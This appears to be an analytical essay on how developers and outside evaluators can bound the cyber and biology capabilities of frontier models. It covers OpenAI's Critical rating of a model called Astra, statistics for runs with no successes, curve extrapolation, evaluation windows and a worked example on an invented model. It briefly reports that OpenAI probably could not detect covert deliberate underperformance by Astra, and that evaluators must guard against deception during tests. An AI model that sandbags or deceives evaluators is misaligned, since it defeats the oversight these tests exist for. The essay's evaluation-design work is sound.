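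On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. OpenAI called the new results preliminary, but it immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical.

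The August statement reversed the usual burden of proof by having the developer add safeguards unless it can rule a capability out, rather than only once a test has demonstrated it. When safeguards depend on a demonstrated capability, a short or badly run test can help the developer avoid them because it finds less. Such a test can't rule the capability out, so under the August statement the safeguards stay on. Some models will therefore get safeguards they did not need.

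No test can rule out every capability, so a developer also needs a rule for when the burden of proof shifts. For OpenAI, it shifted because Astra had performed strongly enough in the preliminary tests. This rule brings back part of the original problem, because a model whose preliminary runs were stopped too early might never score high enough to shift the burden.

By September, OpenAI could report that Astra had broken into the official release of a browser, after 41 hours of total work, and into a hardened operating system. Astra had also found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine during a benchmark about known ones. It had further successes in Irregular's tests, including finding a flaw that let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in.

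OpenAI's plain-language summary of its decision matches the first condition. The hardest part of that condition to satisfy is the word "many", since OpenAI describes two targets in its expert-led tests and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But the failed attacks in Irregular's tests could not cancel the successful ones in OpenAI's, and could have mattered only in an argument that Astra was below the threshold.

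OpenAI did make such an argument about biology, concluding in Astra's system card that the model is below Critical because it scored under the threshold on four tests of biological prediction. On the test of predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The conclusion assumes that a model failing these tests could not do the more dangerous work they stand in for. OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and expects to change them as it learns more.

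### A flat curve over a wide range of budgets

If a model's success rate stops rising well before the largest budget tested, more budget would probably add little. This assumes that whatever stopped the model would also stop it with more tokens or time.

A plateau is more convincing when it spans more doublings of the budget. A curve that is flat from 50 to 100 million tokens spans one doubling, while one that is flat from 10 million to 1 billion spans more than six. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes in a test that allowed six hours, a fairly convincing plateau because it covers a twelvefold range of run time.

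A curve that is flat at zero is much weaker evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but never within the first five hours. A plot of its success rate from three minutes to five hours, a hundredfold range, would have been flat. Any single task can look like this, because the success rate stays near zero until the budget approaches what the task requires. A plateau is stronger evidence on a suite where the model has solved tasks of many lengths and harder ones remain.

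The test itself can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues list turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of the context window as possible causes. In their main experiment, a model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens in each call, whatever its total budget. A model that needed 40,000 tokens of unbroken reasoning for one step might therefore stall whether its total budget was 10 million tokens or 1 billion. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and present their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

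Measuring the slope at the cap can show that a curve has flattened under one protocol. Before using that plateau as an upper bound, an evaluator should change the protocol and check that the plateau remains.

### Extending the curve past the tested budget

When the curve is still rising, an evaluator can extend it. In AISI's illustrative case, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget keeps adding the same number of percentage points, as it roughly did in AISI's tests, the success rate follows the line

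*p*(*t*) = 30 + 17.9 × log₁₀(*t* / 50 million),

where *p* is the success rate in percent and *t* is the number of tokens. At 500 million tokens it gives about 48%.

The line may not continue. It can't be right everywhere, since it gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and a rate above 100% beyond about 410 billion. Other curves pass through both points. One is an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, steepens until it reaches 50% and then levels off. Another rises to 30% and stays there.

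| Curve through the same two points | At 500 million tokens | At 5 billion | Budget needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48% | 66% | about 660 million |
| S-shaped | 66% | 90% | about 180 million |
| Flat after 50 million | 30% | 30% | Never reaches it |

If a developer's threshold were 50% at 500 million tokens, the straight line would put the model just below it, and the S-shaped curve would put it well above. Two data points are not enough to choose between the line and the curve.

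A straight line is a valid upper bound if the real curve never gets steeper after the last measured point. *When Agents Slow Down* offers some support for this assumption, since its agents' gains flattened at large budgets on all four benchmarks. But it measures the quality of solutions, which can keep improving by small amounts, whereas an attack either works or doesn't. A model that has only begun to succeed is on the part of an S-shaped curve that is still steepening. A straight line is therefore most likely to underestimate a model when it is first becoming dangerous.

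An average can also hide a sharp rise in the model's success at an attack that matters. A suite's success rate might rise smoothly to 48% while the model's chance of completing one network attack jumps from zero to 90%.

### Zero successes and repeated attempts

A model that fails every run might still succeed some of the time. If it fails in all of *n* independent runs, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

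*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 26%. A two-sided 95% interval extends to 31% because it splits the 5% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. An evaluator who needs only the upper limit can assign the whole 5% to it.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% over 20 attempts. Developers already report some results based on several attempts. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without its source code, and OpenAI scores the best of four attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and Sol 68.7%.

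Combining the two formulas shows that a short series of failures rules out little. The last column uses an assumed run length of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was faster there.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate per run | Highest chance of a success in 20 attempts | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% | 18 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% | 53 days |
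| 59 | 5% | 64% | 105 days |
| 299 | 1% | 18% | 531 days |

To show that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding in *k* attempts, an evaluator needs about 28 × *k* runs without a success, or 569 runs for 20 attempts. That many runs are possible for a ten-minute puzzle but very hard for a two-day network attack.

These figures assume that the attacker's runs resemble the evaluator's and that each run is independent. If some targets are much easier than others, the formula overstates what repetition achieves, which is the safer direction of error for an upper bound. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, for example, Sol's average success rate was 27%, so 20 independent attempts should solve nearly every challenge. But Sol solved only six of the ten challenges at least once, and more attempts might never have solved the other four.

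The formula gives too low a number, which is the more dangerous error, when later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones. This can happen because an attacker can read the record of a failed run and give the next run a list of passwords found and routes that led nowhere. On a real network, a failed attempt might instead alert the defenders and ruin the later ones.

### Making the test easier than the attack

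Evaluators can also give the model more help than the threshold allows. If the model still fails, it would presumably have failed without the extra help. This assumes that the extra help makes the task easier and that the evaluators have thought of the kinds of help that matter.

The simplest step is to remove refusals, since a refusal doesn't show that the model can't answer. When OpenAI uses a version of Astra that still refuses some biology questions, it counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. On another, about errors in laboratory protocols, the score rose only from 41% to 45%, so refusals could not have hidden a score above the 54% threshold.

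For cyber tests, using a version of the model trained not to refuse is more useful than counting refusals as successes. One refusal can end a run of many hours, and counting it as a success would give evaluators little information about the steps the model never attempted.

A better scaffold or a hint can reveal an ability a model almost has. On AgentCyberRange, hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate inside the networks from 32% to 46%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that predictions of benchmark accuracy improve when they account for both a model's capability and how much of a hint it received. A developer might use this relationship to estimate what a later model could do without hints. The paper leaves safety tests to future work, and only one of its five model families was built as a series for studying scaling.

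A test meant to rule the capability out could also let experts steer the model. OpenAI's experts gave Astra no ideas in the browser test, which was right for a test of what the model could do without human intervention. If the model failed even with expert help, that would be stronger evidence that it could not succeed alone. If it succeeded, the test would not show whether the model had reached the threshold, because the experts might have supplied an idea the model lacked.

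When an attack is a chain of steps, the help that saves the most run time is starting the model partway through. A model can't complete the whole attack more often than it can complete the hardest stage from a favourable starting point. Suppose a full attack takes 40 hours and its hardest stage takes five. Fifty-nine attempts at that stage would take about 295 hours and, if all of them failed, would put an upper bound of 5% on the success rate for the whole attack. Fifty-nine full runs would take 2,360 hours.

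The shortcut works only if every route passes through that stage. AISI built the route in The Last Ones and can choose such a stage, although models sometimes find a shorter route. Zero Energy has no planned route, so a stage that looks unavoidable may not be. The starting point also has to be at least as good as any the model could reach by itself. A model that broke into the earlier machines might have noticed something there that the evaluator's summary leaves out.

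None of these methods gives a reliable upper bound if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra.

### A margin for later checkpoints and cheaper tokens

An upper bound describes one checkpoint at one time. Developers often keep training a model after outside tests begin, and a later checkpoint can be stronger, as Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones suggest. If a developer releases a stronger checkpoint than the one tested, the upper bound no longer applies.

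Falling token prices make the bound less reliable even if the model stays the same. In AISI's example, an attacker can afford 50 million tokens per attempt. If the price falls to a tenth, the attacker can afford 500 million, and the success rate rises from 30% to 48% on the straight line or 66% on the S-shaped curve. A developer that tested only up to the budget an attacker could afford on release day would have missed this increase.

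In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) used METR's data on long tasks to simulate how late evaluators would notice new capabilities. The simulated delays were substantial when evaluators had limited budgets and used the usual approach. Bova recommends wider use of METR's logistic method, which reduces the delays. That method needs tasks that the newest model still fails, and AISI's puzzles no longer provide enough of them.

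OpenAI allows for uncertainty mainly by acting before the evidence is complete. It strengthened controls on Astra in August while its tests were still preliminary. It also treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might change that classification. A numerical margin would be easier to check. For example, a developer could state how far token prices can fall without changing its conclusion, or how much a later checkpoint can improve before the tests must be repeated.

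The size of such a margin depends on the pace of progress. If AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time held, the longest tasks that frontier models could complete would be about 1.6 times as long after three months and 2.4 times as long after six. Those factors describe progress across successive models, so they are only a rough guide to how much one model might improve between checkpoints.

### Minimum informative budgets and cheaper forecasts

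AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its tests by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the token budget increases. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 80 puzzles with 10 million tokens, 47 with 25 million, and 50 with budgets of 50, 100 or 200 million. The minimum informative budget is then about 50 million tokens, because the model solves no more puzzles with a larger one.

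The evaluator in this example had to do runs of 200 million tokens to learn that 50 million was enough. The evaluator can save tokens later only if 50 million is also enough for the next model. Newer models have often kept making progress at budgets where older ones stalled, so each generation needs at least a few much longer runs as a check.

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, a problem it listed as an open question in July 2026. Other researchers have since published several partial answers, most of which make evaluations cheaper. Only some predict what a longer run would achieve.

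Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning comes closest to what AISI wants. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) has language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read the first 5% to 20% of an agent's run and forecast its best score at later points. The baseline is to assume that the best score so far never improves. The method needs at least three scored results in the part of the run that the forecasters see. A task such as gradually making a program faster provides them, but a hacking puzzle has no score until the agent finds the flag. A cyber range with many counted steps would suit the method better.

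Its measure of skill also excludes runs whose best score does not change after the cut, which are reported separately. These runs matter most for an upper bound, because the evaluator needs to know whether a run that looks stuck will stay stuck.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) instead uses what is known about a model's general capability to estimate where the model will start on a task and how quickly it will improve. It then uses the run so far to estimate what the remaining budget would add. An unreleased model may be more capable than every model used to make the estimates, so the evaluator would have to extrapolate in both capability and budget.

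Another approach stops a run once its result seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains classifiers on the past runs of other agents and applies them at each step of a new agent's run. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, it could stop about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy. This saved about a third of the input tokens and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

An error of that size is harmless when comparing two good models, but it could make an upper bound too low. If 35 of every 100 runs stop early and 5% of those predictions are wrong, nearly two runs in 100 get the wrong result. A model that succeeds once in 100 runs could lose its only success. The risk is greatest when a new model has learned to recover from situations where all the older models failed.

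*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) avoids long runs by selecting questions from ordinary benchmarks whose combined scores best predict results on expensive agent benchmarks. Its predictions match the quality of those from a smaller sample of agent tasks, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. This could help a developer decide which of 20 checkpoints deserves a full cyber test, but it can't predict how that checkpoint would perform with ten times the budget unless the agent benchmark scores it relies on came from runs that long.

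AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task or a group of tasks once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success.

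The optstop tool reduces the number of runs but not their length. It could still help with an upper bound by moving money from easy tasks, where ten more repetitions would change nothing, to longer runs on the hardest ones. Even with optstop and the forecasting methods, evaluators still need to run some attempts far past the usual limit.

### Time and access before release

Evaluators can do long runs only if they have access to the model for long enough. AISI's four-day window for GPT-6.2 Astra capped every run on Zero Energy at 96 hours. Limited time also restricted the depth of analysis in a separate AISI study of how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could be monitored, and AISI did not complete the part covering Astra's work as an agent.

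A short window also limits the number of runs. If all 59 runs failed, that would be enough to put an upper bound of 5% on the success rate. But at 42.6 hours per run, completing them in 96 hours would take 30 copies of Zero Energy running in parallel.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

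Four full working weeks span about 26 days from the first Monday to the last Friday. If half of that time were available for runs, one copy of Zero Energy could complete seven runs of 42.6 hours each, and nine copies could complete the 59 runs. A single run could instead last almost two weeks.

Signatories also commit to providing enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". The Code does not define "sufficiently long" in tokens or hours. Evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its reasoning.

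The Code requires evaluators to adjust the model's compute budget, scaffold and tools, and to fine-tune and prompt it, so that they elicit at least as much capability as the relevant misusers could. Evaluators must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them during the test.

That standard can imply very large budgets. For security threats from outside a company, the Code describes a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, even $1 million would buy about 435 billion tokens, or more than 4,000 runs of 100 million tokens each. A real group would have other expenses, but it could still afford far more attempts than AISI made.

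The Code also provides an easier route for a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe. The new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. The comparison must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement errors. Lightweight benchmarks are weak evidence for comparing cyber capability, because a low limit on run length or tokens can make a stronger model look equal to a weaker one.

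### A report on an invented model

Suppose an outside evaluator has 20 working days with H-3, a checkpoint of an unreleased model trained not to refuse. The developer's threshold is a 10% chance that an attacker who makes 20 attempts could use the model, without steering it, to take over a particular hardened network. The attack has three stages, and the third is the hardest. Reviewers have looked for ways around it and found none.

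The evaluator makes 12 full runs, then 60 shorter runs that begin at the third stage with all the access the model needs and a hint about the weakness there. The report could read:

| Finding | Evidence | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| Shown: H-3 can reach the third stage unaided | It did so in 7 of 12 full runs | 400 million tokens and 96 hours |
| Not shown: a complete attack | 0 of 12 full runs; 4 were still running at the limit | 400 million tokens and 96 hours |
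| Ruled out at 95% confidence: a success rate above 4.9% per attempt | 0 of 60 runs from the third stage | 100 million tokens and 12 hours on the third stage |
| Ruled out at 95% confidence: more than a 10% chance over two attempts | The same 60 runs allow at most 9.5% | The same |
| Not ruled out: more than a 10% chance over 20 attempts | The same 60 runs allow up to 63% | The same |
| Not tested: larger budgets, later checkpoints, human steering and other networks | None | None |

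H-3 never completed the attack, but the evaluator can't rule out that it exceeds the developer's threshold. Ruling that out by the same method would take 569 failed runs from the third stage. The runs would take more than 28 days on ten copies of the network, which is longer than the test window, or about a week on 40 copies. At $2.30 per million tokens, they would cost at most about $131,000.

If the developer doesn't pay for those runs, it should apply the stricter safeguards. If it pays and every run fails, it can release H-3 under the lighter safeguards, on the assumption that attackers use no more than 100 million tokens and 12 hours per attempt on the third stage. The report should state the token price behind that assumption and require a new test if the price falls or the developer trains the model further.
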